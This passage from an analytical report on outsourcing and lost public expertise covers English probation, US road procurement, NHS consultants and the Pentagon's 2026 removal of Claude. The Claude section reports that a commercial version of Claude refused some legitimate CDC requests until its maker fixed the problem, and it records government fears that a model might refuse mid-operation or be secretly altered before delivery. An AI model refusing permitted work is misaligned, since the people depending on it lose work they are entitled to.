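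The agency continued to contract out some help with rehabilitation, mostly to charities. By October 2024 these contracts were meeting their targets for timeliness, except those for accommodation, and audits of the largest showed slightly better quality. The contracted work improved while the work taken back in-house got worse, although it was narrower than supervision and providers reported that a third of completed referrals did not fully achieve their aims.

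| Measure | Around the time of the return | Latest figure from the 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Probation officers, full-time equivalent | 4,457 (June 2021) | 5,636 (March 2025) |
| Probation officer posts vacant | 14% (September 2021) | 21% (March 2025) |
| Probation officers with four years' service or less | 28% (March 2021) | 38% (March 2025) |
| Staff leaving in a year | 6.2% (to March 2021) | 9.3% (to March 2025) |
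| Performance targets met | 8 of 16 (July 2021 to March 2022) | 7 of 27 (2024–25) |
| Cases at high or very high risk in the community | 19,399 (June 2021) | 36,413 (December 2024) |

Some of these comparisons are rough. The agency added targets and changed others, so the fall from 50 to 26 per cent overstates the decline by an unknown amount. Inspectors also changed their methods after 2018–19, but the share of cases with an adequate assessment of harm fell by more than half, and only a drastic change of method could explain all of that.

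Inspectors rated no local unit "Good" in either of the last two annual rounds. In the year to February 2025 they rated 14 of 24 units "Inadequate" and the other ten "Requires improvement", according to Guernsey Press' *Probation Service work to keep people safe 'consistently insufficient'* (2025). HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) covers a further 19, of which eight were "Inadequate" and 11 "Requires improvement". The two rounds covered different units, so the smaller share of "Inadequate" ratings may mean little. Both regions that inspectors revisited during a special inspection of public protection had improved, which is more encouraging, although neither had reached a sufficient standard.

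That inspection eventually covered all 12 regions. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National findings* (2026), published in September, describes committed leaders and a clearer focus on public safety, but says that staff too often missed patterns of harmful behaviour. It also says that staff relied too much on procedure and too little on professional judgement because of staff shortages, turnover, inexperience and constant policy changes.

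### Why capacity returned more slowly than control

Unlike Network Rail, the merged Probation Service inherited a workforce that was too small to do the job, with severe shortages from both of its predecessors. The chief inspector, Justin Russell, told Personnel Today that none of the public service's divisions was ever fully staffed in the six years after the 2014 reform. At the time of one inspection, they were short of 615 probation officers. The audit office says staff later became less experienced partly because of the merger and partly because qualified staff had left as a result of the earlier reform.

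Replacing those officers was slow, even though the agency met its recruitment targets for trainees. Trainees cannot carry a full officer's workload until they qualify, and about 17 per cent drop out, so an intake of 1,500 produces roughly 1,250 officers two years later. The agency cut its target to 500 in 2023–24, which would produce about 415. The audit office's figures imply that around 370 officers were leaving each year, so that intake would do little more than replace them.

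The agency had also set its staffing targets too low. It calculated how many staff it needed, then reduced the figure to what it could afford, which was 95 per cent of the need in 2023–24. It could also train only a limited number of people at once. By 2023, Russell was warning that the influx of new staff "has created its own problems", because all of them needed training and mentoring (Personnel Today, 2023). The experienced officers who could mentor them also had the most difficult cases.

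The agency had also badly underestimated how many staff it needed, so for three years after the merger it planned to hire far too few. In 2022 it began to check its assumptions about how long each task takes, mostly by surveying front-line staff. Staff said that a first risk assessment and sentence plan took 7.2 hours on average, but managers thought six should be enough and used that figure. Even with such reductions, the agency found in 2024 that supervising offenders required about 15,700 full-time staff. Its target had been 10,300, and it had 8,300.

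Estimates also rose after Network Rail and the US Coast Guard took work back. But it isn't clear that contracting out caused the ignorance about how long probation work took, since the trusts that ran probation before 2014 may have had no better idea.

### Riskier cases and crowded prisons

Another explanation for the poor results is that the job became harder. The total caseload hardly changed and stood at 241,540 in March 2025, but more of the cases were high-risk. Between June 2021 and December 2024, the number of high-risk and very high-risk cases in the community rose by 88 per cent while the number of probation officers rose by about 19 per cent, so the number of these cases per officer rose from 4.4 to 6.9. Officers also have medium-risk cases, but only they can take the high-risk and very high-risk ones.

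Prison crowding added to the pressure. From October 2023, the government released some prisoners early to free up cells. More than 13,325 people had left prison under the first scheme by June 2024, but probation received no extra resources to supervise them. Further schemes followed, each with its own rules. The agency counted around 100 national proposals to change probation procedures in 2023–24, and estimated that staff would need a week to read the guidance.

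But early release cannot explain how the problems began. The agency's own audits were already finding substandard work in 2021–22, and in January 2022, almost two years before the first early releases, the agency introduced a scheme that let overloaded offices pause some rehabilitation. The pandemic better explains some of these early problems, particularly the backlog of unpaid work. Reoffending rose from 31 to 36 per cent between spring 2021 and summer 2023, but the pandemic also complicates that comparison because the starting rate was unusually low.

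Youth justice services give some idea of what stable staffing can do. In 2025–26 the same inspectorate rated 12 of 19 services "Good" or "Outstanding" and none "Inadequate", and described strong, stable teams with manageable caseloads. The comparison with probation is loose, because these services supervise children and inspectors judge them by different standards, but they too work with people who may be dangerous.

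Most likely, riskier cases and early releases explain much of the decline after 2021, and the service could not absorb them because it was already short of experienced staff. None of this shows that the companies would have done better. Politicians had warned before the merger that it would not be enough. PoliticsHome's *Stretched probation staff facing unreasonably high workloads watchdog warns ministers* quotes Daisy Cooper, a Liberal Democrat MP, who called ending the private contracts "clearly necessary" but not "nearly enough".

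### Doing less, and using AI to save time

The agency has tried to cut its workload to match its staffing. Since April 2024 officers have largely stopped contact in the last third of many people's time on licence, the part of a sentence served after release. Since April 2025 they have ended supervision after 16 weeks for people considered less likely to reoffend or cause harm, although some of those eligible have up to a 49 per cent chance of reoffending. When the audit office reported in October 2025, the agency did not know how either change affected public safety. It planned to evaluate how staff carried out the first change, but not whether more people reoffended.

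A larger programme, Our Future Probation Service, aims to cut workloads by 25 per cent by April 2027. The agency expected to be 3,150 staff short in supervision even after its planned recruitment. In September 2025 it estimated that new sentencing policies would add work for another 1,250 people. It also estimated that related policy changes would save the work of 750 people and better processes and software the work of 1,700, leaving it about 1,950 short. The government has promised up to £700 million more a year for probation by 2028–29, but thousands more people will also wear electronic tags.

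In February 2026, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee concluded that the probation service had been "pushed to the brink of collapse" (Webster, 2026, *The probation service is teetering on the brink*). In May they told the Ministry of Justice that its reply was inadequate on four of their five recommendations, including those on reducing workloads and training staff (Beyond the Vote, 2026, *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Justice*).

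The most widely used AI tool is Justice Transcribe, which records supervision meetings and writes summaries for the case file. Staff had used it for 150,000 meetings by February 2026 and for 1.5 million by mid-September, when it had more than 12,000 users, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. The ministry reported that the tool cut time spent on notes by 75 per cent in early pilots, and later reported a cut of 50 per cent.

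The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) estimates that the tool had saved about 200,000 hours by the end of July. It assumes that the tool saves ten minutes per meeting, and calls the figure "an illustrative estimate only". On the same assumption, use at the rate seen between late July and mid-September would save nearly 400,000 hours a year, equivalent to some 240 full-time employees working about 1,600 hours each. This would be useful, but it is a small part of the 1,700 the agency hopes to gain from all its new processes and software.

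These figures measure how often staff use the tool, not whether its summaries are accurate or supervision has improved. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper commissioned by the inspectorate, warns against assuming that automation saves time overall. Staff may have to check the output carefully, and the extra work may fall on someone else. When police in Hertfordshire tried using AI to draft witness statements, officers saved time, but colleagues and prosecutors then had to deal with every version of each statement. The paper also suggests that taking notes by hand may help some officers build a relationship with the people they supervise.

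The ministry is testing a similar tool for the reports courts use in sentencing, and says the pilot will assess both efficiency and report quality. For ordinary supervision, an evaluation would need to compare summaries with recordings and find out which errors officers catch. Officers reviewing a summary have to notice when something important is missing, and inspectors already find that many officers lack the experience to recognise signs of danger in the information they have.

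## How typical these cases are: statistical studies of contracting out

Railtrack, Astute, Deepwater, Phoenix and the probation companies are well documented because they went wrong. Auditors, judges and parliamentary committees rarely spend years on a contract that worked. These cases can therefore show how a public body loses control of work it has handed over, but not how often that happens, so they are compatible with contracting out usually doing no harm.

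Studies that cover many contracts or public bodies avoid most of this bias because they include both successes and failures. However, they are limited to what governments record, which includes prices, delays and staff numbers but not whether anyone in a department could still tell good work from bad. Most of the research therefore tests one part of the argument about hollowing at a time, often with a rough measure.

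### Refuse, water and services that are harder to specify

Researchers have compared costs more often than anything else. In *Is private production of public services cheaper than public production?*, Bel, Fageda and Warner (2010) pooled the results of all the econometric studies of private refuse collection and water distribution. They used meta-regression, a method for finding which features of the studies, such as the period or the type of service, explain why their results differ. They found no systematic support for the claim that private production costs less. In an earlier version, they traced the disagreements between studies to differences in period, service and policy environment, and advised governments to think less about who delivers a service and more about competition and the cost of managing contracts.

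This finding fits poorly with Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which the contractor is always cheaper. The model leaves out the cost of choosing and supervising a contractor, and a town with only one bidder may see little of any saving. But the finding isn't evidence of hollowing either, because it concerns the cost of two fairly standard services, and an average close to zero can hide large savings in some places and losses in others.

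Refuse and water are also among the easier services to write a contract for. In a 2019 review, *Outsourcing Public Services*, the economists Fredrik Andersson, Henrik Jordahl and Jens Josephson sorted services by how hard it is to specify and enforce what the government wants. Contracting out had mostly done well on both cost and quality where this was easy. Results were mixed for services with serious contracting problems, and on balance favoured public provision. This is roughly what the theory of incomplete contracts predicts, and it suggests that probation and submarine design are poor guides to how contracting out works for refuse collection. But the review compares cost and quality, so it cannot show whether the public bodies that got good results could still have done the work themselves.

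### Highway engineers who buy roadworks

American states offer a better test of how much a customer benefits from expertise. They hire private firms to build and resurface roads, while engineers in each state's transport department plan the projects, write the contracts and supervise the work. Contracting out is nearly universal, but the number and quality of the engineers vary.

Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed officials and road builders about a standard job, resurfacing five miles of a two-lane road, and compared their answers with the costs of real projects. Costs per lane-mile were almost 20 per cent (about $70,000) higher in states whose respondents expressed one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the states differ) more concern about the cost of consultants. Costs were 16 per cent lower in states with one standard deviation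 more highway employees per resident.

*State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025), a later version, reports answers from 123 officials and 211 contractors. About 88 per cent of the officials were worried about understaffing, and 64 per cent said that reliance on consultants raised costs, as did 78 per cent of the contractors. One contractor complained that outside inspectors asked the road builder for its quantities and copied them down. If this is common, some states are paying for checks that verify nothing, like the certificates on Deepwater's patrol boats. But the evidence is a single remark from a contractor, and contractors are the ones being inspected.

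These comparisons between states are weak evidence of causation. A state with difficult roads may both need more consultants and pay more per mile. Liscow and colleagues tested 79 survey answers against costs, and few of the links remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the 2025 version, the link between staffing and cost is too uncertain to rule out chance.

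The evidence from California is stronger because it comes from comparing projects run by different engineers within one department. Caltrans, the state's transport department, employs about 7,000 engineers in 12 districts. Liscow and colleagues matched roughly 1,700 projects to the engineers in charge and measured the engineers' quality by their pay, adjusted for job title and year. Projects headed by an engineer at the 75th percentile of quality cost 14 per cent less per mile than those headed by one at the 25th, a difference of $384,000 on the median project.

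Pay is an imperfect measure, since it partly reflects length of service. Managers also choose who runs which project, but they seem to give the harder ones to more experienced engineers, which would make good engineers look more expensive than they are.

The quality of the engineer who supervised construction had no detectable effect on total cost on its own. By then, the project head had already settled the plans and the contract. Many of Astute's problems similarly went back to what the ministry agreed to in 1997. A customer that keeps its inspectors but loses the people who decide what to buy may have kept the less valuable expertise.

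Liscow and colleagues also examined what happened when engineers retired, using 228 yearly observations of districts. The table gives the change associated with each additional percentage point of a district's engineers retiring, for projects awarded in the same year.

| Outcome | Average for the district's projects | Median project |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 4.3% higher | 2.3% higher, but could be chance |
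| Cost overrun | 0.38 percentage points higher | 0.35 percentage points higher |
| Duration | 11.7 days longer | 7.6 days longer, on weaker evidence |

An increase of 4.3 per cent is surprisingly large when only one engineer in a hundred has left. Liscow and colleagues suggest this is because the engineers who retire would have run the biggest projects. If each retiree's replacement were one standard deviation worse and took over the largest project, costs would rise by about 6.2 per cent. If the replacements took projects at random from the largest quarter, costs would rise by about 2.8 per cent. The 4.3 per cent estimate falls between the two, and the smaller effect on the median project also suggests that much of the increase comes from a few large contracts.

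By the same estimates, if 1 per cent of Caltrans engineers retired, the state would save $14.4 million a year in pay and benefits, but its roads would cost $80.2 million more. The saving appears in the staff budget and the extra cost in the construction budget, so a manager who has to cut staff costs may never see the loss.

Engineers might choose to retire just before a difficult set of projects, which would exaggerate the effect. But Liscow and colleagues found similar results after allowing for the mix of projects, and most public employees retire when their pension rules make it worthwhile. It is harder to tell whether the effect comes from lost knowledge or a heavier workload. A retirement removes someone who remembers what went wrong last time, but it also leaves fewer people to do the same amount of work, and a newly trained replacement would solve only the workload problem.

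Competition between suppliers may make up for some of a customer's missing expertise. In Liscow and colleagues' data from across the states, each extra bidder was associated with 8.3 per cent lower costs. In California, the quality of the project head mattered more in markets where few of the eligible firms bid, although other measures of competition showed no clear difference.

### Competence across the federal government

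The pattern also appears in a much wider range of purchases than road building. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied 96 bureaus within 23 US federal agencies. Their data covered service and construction contracts worth over $25,000 between 2010 and 2015, according to VoxEU. They measured each bureau's competence with a government survey in which employees rate the overall quality of their own unit's work.

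A simple comparison of bureaus would be misleading. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings, yet their contracts had more delays and overruns than those of the two lowest-rated bureaus, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Justice. This is probably because NASA buys more complicated things.

Decarolis and colleagues therefore used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff as what economists call an instrument, an event that changes a bureau's competence but is unrelated to how difficult its contracts are. They estimate that raising a bureau's competence by one standard deviation cuts days of delay by 23 per cent, cost overruns by 29 per cent and the number of renegotiations by about half. If every bureau reached the level of the top tenth, overruns would fall by $2.6 billion a year.

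The estimates are about ten times larger than those from a simple comparison. Some of that gap makes sense, because competent bureaus take on harder work, which makes them look worse in a simple comparison. But a death can also delay a contract directly, by leaving a job vacant or upsetting colleagues. The method would then attribute some of that delay to lower competence. The competence rating is also based on employees' opinions of their own unit, and most of them don't work on contracts.

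Decarolis and colleagues could not separate the effects of three parts of competence (skill, incentives and cooperation), but several signs suggested that cooperation between co-workers mattered most. That would fit Deepwater, where the Coast Guard's engineers understood the problems but the organisation did not act on what they knew. It also means that the study is not a clean test of the effects of losing technical knowledge.

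Understaffing can do harm even when staff keep their skills. Giuffrida and Raiteri (2022), in *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes*, studied research contracts at the US Air Force Research Lab, using unexpected retirements as an instrument to estimate the effect of staffing. One more procurement officer raised the probability that a contract produced patents by 2.5 percentage points, with the budget and number of purchases held constant. Patents are only one sign of useful research, but the finding suggests that cutting procurement staff can reduce what a government gets from a contract at the same price.

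### Consultants in English hospitals

None of these studies examines whether buying outside help causes the loss of expertise. In *The Big Con* (2023), the economist Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who also wrote about Denmark's digitalisation programmes, argue that it does. Organisations learn by doing, so a government that repeatedly hires consultants gives up the chance to learn, knows less when the next problem arrives, and hires consultants again. They also argue that consulting firms profit from appearing to add more value than they do.

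Critics complain that the book relies heavily on individual scandals and has little systematic evidence. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues found in *Beyond hollowing out* that older claims about consultants and hollowing out also rested on a few case studies and interviews. They therefore collected data on 125 English hospital trusts, the bodies that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, for the six years to 2013–14. The average trust spent about £1.5 million a year on management consultants, and spending nearly trebled over the period.

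Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that trusts with more managers spent more on consultants, the opposite of what we would expect if consultants were replacing managers. They estimate that a trust with 10 per cent more managers spends about £51,600 more on consultants each year, although the coefficient they publish implies roughly twice as much. Managers may hire consultants to support their plans or strengthen their position against senior doctors. Trusts spent less on consultants when more of their managers did similar work themselves, such as planning and organising change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found no sign that spending on consultants led to fewer managers, and concluded that the evidence challenges the hollowing thesis.

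That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Managers made up about 2.2 per cent of the average trust's staff. The published estimates imply that a doubling of spending on consultants is associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in that share, or more than a quarter of all managers. The margin of error includes both the loss of every manager and an increase of more than half, so although the study did not find hollowing, it could easily have missed it.

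The finding that managers drive the use of consultants has a different problem. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the previous year's spending on consultants as one of their instruments for the number of managers. This is valid only if the previous year's spending affects this year's solely through the number of managers. But largely the same researchers have found that trusts that spend heavily on consultants tend to keep doing so. Last year's spending may therefore predict this year's even when the number of managers stays the same.

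That second study covers 120 trusts over four years. PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?* (2021), a summary by three of the researchers, reports that high past spending on consultants predicted high future spending, even though efficiency was between 3.5 and 8 per cent worse, depending on the measure. An earlier paper by Kirkpatrick and colleagues also linked consultants to inefficiency. The average financial loss was small. The University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS* puts it at £10,600 per trust each year, compared with about £1.2 million in consultants' fees.

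Mazzucato and Collington would expect repeat hiring, but it has other explanations. A trust that is building a new hospital may need the same advisers for several years, and the researchers say they don't know exactly why trusts keep going back. A general shortage of managers is unlikely to be the reason, because the trusts that used advisers most had relatively more managers. But the studies counted managers without testing their skills, so a trust's managers could have lost the ability to plan a reorganisation on their own even if their number hadn't fallen.

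Consulting can also help the organisation that buys it. In *What Does Consulting Do?*, Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) found that consulting raised private firms' productivity, with larger gains for firms that had been less productive, and that the firms contracted out less labour afterwards. These findings count against the broadest version of the argument in *The Big Con*, which covers businesses as well as governments. They are less informative about hospitals, where no competitor takes over if management gets worse.

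NHS organisations may also be buying expertise that the service already has. In 2026 Sturdy's team produced the first national study of internal consultancy teams in the English NHS. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* says these teams are often hard to find, so a trust may hire an outside firm when another part of the service could have helped. Several teams are now forming a network. The university is promoting these teams, so its claim that they offer better value than many outside firms needs an independent test. But the study suggests that making sure staff know which colleagues can do the work would be a cheaper remedy than recruitment.

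### How often governments take work back

American local governments often bring contracted services back in-house, usually with far less publicity than Network Rail or the Probation Service received. *Privatization and its reverse*, by Hefetz and Warner, developed a way to link local governments' answers to successive national surveys to see which services had changed hands. *Insourcing and Outsourcing* (Warner and Hefetz, 2012) used survey data on 67 kinds of service and found that between 2002 and 2007 governments took back about as many services as they newly contracted out.

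The next five years were similar. According to Warner (2017), 49 per cent of services stayed public between 2007 and 2012, 30 per cent stayed private, 11 per cent were new contracts and 10 per cent were reversals. Private providers delivered about 40 per cent of the services in 2007, and a quarter of those had returned to public provision by 2012. That share would be much lower if contracting out usually left governments unable to take services back.

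City managers' reasons for taking work back included poor service, disappointing savings and difficulty monitoring the contractor. Some said that their own government had become more efficient, the opposite of what one would expect from hollowing. Municipalities reversed contracts with for-profit firms twice as often as contracts with other local governments. But in every survey from 2002 to 2012, at most half of municipalities evaluated their private contracts, so many would have had trouble knowing whether to take a service back.

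The surveys count decisions to bring work back, not how well the work went afterwards, so the return of probation in England and Wales would count as a success. They also don't show whether old contracts are harder to reverse than recent ones. The 30 per cent of services that stayed private may include some that towns were satisfied with and others that towns could no longer take back.

Most local services are also easier to rebuild than a submarine design team. A town that takes back refuse collection can buy standard lorries and hire drivers who already know the job, often from the departing contractor. Neighbouring towns still run the service and can give advice. The high rate of reversal is good evidence that governments can recover this kind of work, but it is little evidence that they can recover work that only one or two organisations in a country know how to do.

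Australia's federal government is trying to reverse contracting out on a much larger scale. In an audit published in 2023, its finance department counted the equivalent of almost 54,000 full-time outside workers in 2021–22, at a cost of A$20.8 billion. The public service had about 144,000 staff of its own. Later in 2023, the government told agencies that their own employees should do core work, such as drafting legislation and leading policy development.

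The audit shows how much the government had come to rely on outsiders, but not which skills its staff had lost. It counted consultants, temporary staff and the employees of firms that ran whole services, and an agency can hire extra people to answer telephones without losing the ability to draft a law. For the same reason, lower spending on outsiders would be weak evidence that agencies had recovered lost skills. A better test would be whether they can now do work, or reject a contractor's bad advice, in cases where they could not have done so in 2022.

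### Where the causal evidence is strongest

The best causal evidence is on the effects of losing capable staff from a public body. The studies of California's engineers and of federal bureaus use retirements and deaths, which governments mostly do not choose, and both find higher costs or overruns and longer delays. These results make it unlikely that the harm from lost expertise at Railtrack or on Astute was unique to those cases.

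The evidence that contracting out causes the loss is much weaker. Of these studies, only the one on hospitals tests this directly, and its result is too imprecise to settle the question. A convincing test would follow similar public bodies, some that contracted work out and some that did not, and check every few years whether their staff could still do the work or spot a bad job.

For now, the danger seems low for refuse collection and similar services, which are easy to specify and often taken back by local governments. It is probably higher for engineering and other work in which the customer has to make difficult choices before anyone can write a contract. For submarine design, payroll and probation, the individual cases are still the main evidence, and nobody knows how many similar contracts went well.

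## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

Researchers who study outsourcing have decades of contracts to draw on, but governments have used AI language models for only a few years. In 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) ordered its staff to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model. This was an early test of how easily a government can drop an AI supplier. The military was relying on Claude in a war with Iran. One contractor thought certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, but the Pentagon declared the removal complete after seven months.

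### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic joined with Amazon Web Services and the data-analysis company Palantir to offer it on a cloud service certified for classified information, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish article that draws on the BBC's reporting. The Pentagon came to use Claude mainly through Palantir, Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune. Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

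The value of the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was a poor guide to how much the Pentagon depended on Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is small by military standards, but Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, and for some time it was the only one.

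The Pentagon's leaders seem to have noticed their dependence on Claude by accident. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports an account that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave on a podcast. After US forces raided Venezuela in January 2026 and captured Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine. Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed, or refused a request, during the next raid. He took the problem to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and said the leadership was shocked to be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

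### The dispute over two restrictions

Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

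Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits on how the armed forces use their tools, and that no company should hold a veto over them. It also worried that commanders could not easily plan around software that might refuse a request in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic's defenders could answer that the company was offering flexibility, but a military would understandably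 dislike the arrangement.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger or as something the Pentagon could not do without.

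Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The label usually applies to suppliers from hostile countries, and the law he cited defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, so the military was using Anthropic's products to fight a war while phasing them out.

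### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism of the government and had denied the company a fair process. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it objected to the designation and to the much wider ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

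The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By August nobody disputed that once the Pentagon had installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic could not reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

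The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other designation. At a hearing in May, two of its three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were enough to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department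 of War*.

Anthropic's lack of access does not fully answer the appeals court's concern, because a model can refuse a request due to how its maker trained it, without anyone intervening at the time. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The military used a separate version with fewer restrictions, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. With any supplier's model, such tests make an unexpected refusal less likely but cannot cover every situation.

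### Spreadsheets and slow-rolling

The Reuters report in Air Force Times on the early part of the phase-out draws on interviews with staff, former officials and contractors, many of them anonymous. An official said people were now using tools such as Microsoft Excel for some of Claude's former work, including searching large datasets. Software developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which many of them used. Staff who had built AI agents to sift through data expected to lose those too. Parts of Maven also depended on prompts and workflows that Palantir had built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild some of its software around another model.

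New software also needs certification before it can run on military networks. One contractor expected this to take months, and Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said it could take 12 to 18 months if a new system replaced an existing one.

One Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change. This is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems, because people may resent losing a good tool and still manage without it. Several of those interviewed thought Claude was the best model available, and a contractor complained that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

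Others expected that the order would not last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting a settlement before the deadline. That expectation was reasonable. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and in April the White House was discussing a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, with the company. The administration still did not agree on its policy in September. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban that month despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Some of the delay therefore reflects political uncertainty and would have occurred even if the software had been easy to replace.

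### A faster exit than contractors expected

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. By early March the Pentagon had also brought in xAI and was trying to get Google's models approved. Installing and testing the replacements took longer than finding them. In June the Pentagon was still testing all three companies' models on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

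On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

| Issue | Expectation early in the phase-out | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a replacement | Months, or 12 to 18 months for an existing system | About 90% of the work moved by 10 September |
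| Maven | Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it | Moved "months ago" according to Michael, but accounts conflict |
| The deadline | Some staff expected a settlement first | Use ended in early October, over a month late |
| Effect on the work | Lost productivity and some manual searches | "No operational impact" according to Palantir |

Most reports of these outcomes come from people with a stake in them. Michael was defending his department's policy, and it is unclear whether his 90 per cent figure refers to systems, users or tasks. The replacements may have got through certification so quickly because the Pentagon tested them more efficiently or because it tested them less.

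Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier. Genbeta reports that Claude was still inside Maven more than a month after the deadline. It also cites former officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, who said the military used Claude until late September for intelligence work and for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be partly true, since Palantir may have added other models to Maven by the summer without removing Claude, and some users may have stayed with the model they knew. But Michael said that *all* the work had moved, which is hard to reconcile with any use of Claude in Maven in September. Maven was one of the systems in which Claude was most deeply embedded, so if Genbeta's sources are right, the hardest part of the switch took almost the whole seven months.

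Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no effect on operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Michael went further, saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Neither claim comes with measurements. A US official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that tasks that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so the remark is not a fair comparison of the models. But it suggests that no one could easily establish whether the replacement affected operations without asking the people who do the work.

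Even allowing for these doubts, the switch went much faster than Saunders estimated. Britain's Ministry of Defence took more than a decade to start recovering its authority over submarine design.

### Why Anthropic was replaceable

Competition is the main reason. The Pentagon could choose among several companies that had comparable models and wanted the business, whereas Britain had only one yard for Astute. A ready rival limits what any supplier can demand. Palantir's software also made switching easier because it sits between the users and the model. Sankar says people who build applications on it can now choose models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, or models whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had said only that its products were integrated with Anthropic's and would "probably" work with others in future, according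 to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

The Pentagon also kept a working fallback. Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude already on military networks, so staff could keep using them while testing replacements, and were still using them after the deadline. Canada's government had no fallback after it retired its old payroll system.

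The Pentagon, not Anthropic, asked for new terms in this dispute. Anthropic did not raise its price or lower its quality, and the restrictions it defended were older than the Pentagon's dependence on it, so the dispute was not ordinary hold-up. Still, the Pentagon's leaders feared that Anthropic might one day use its position to interfere in an operation, and that fear shaped their decisions even though Anthropic had not threatened to do so.

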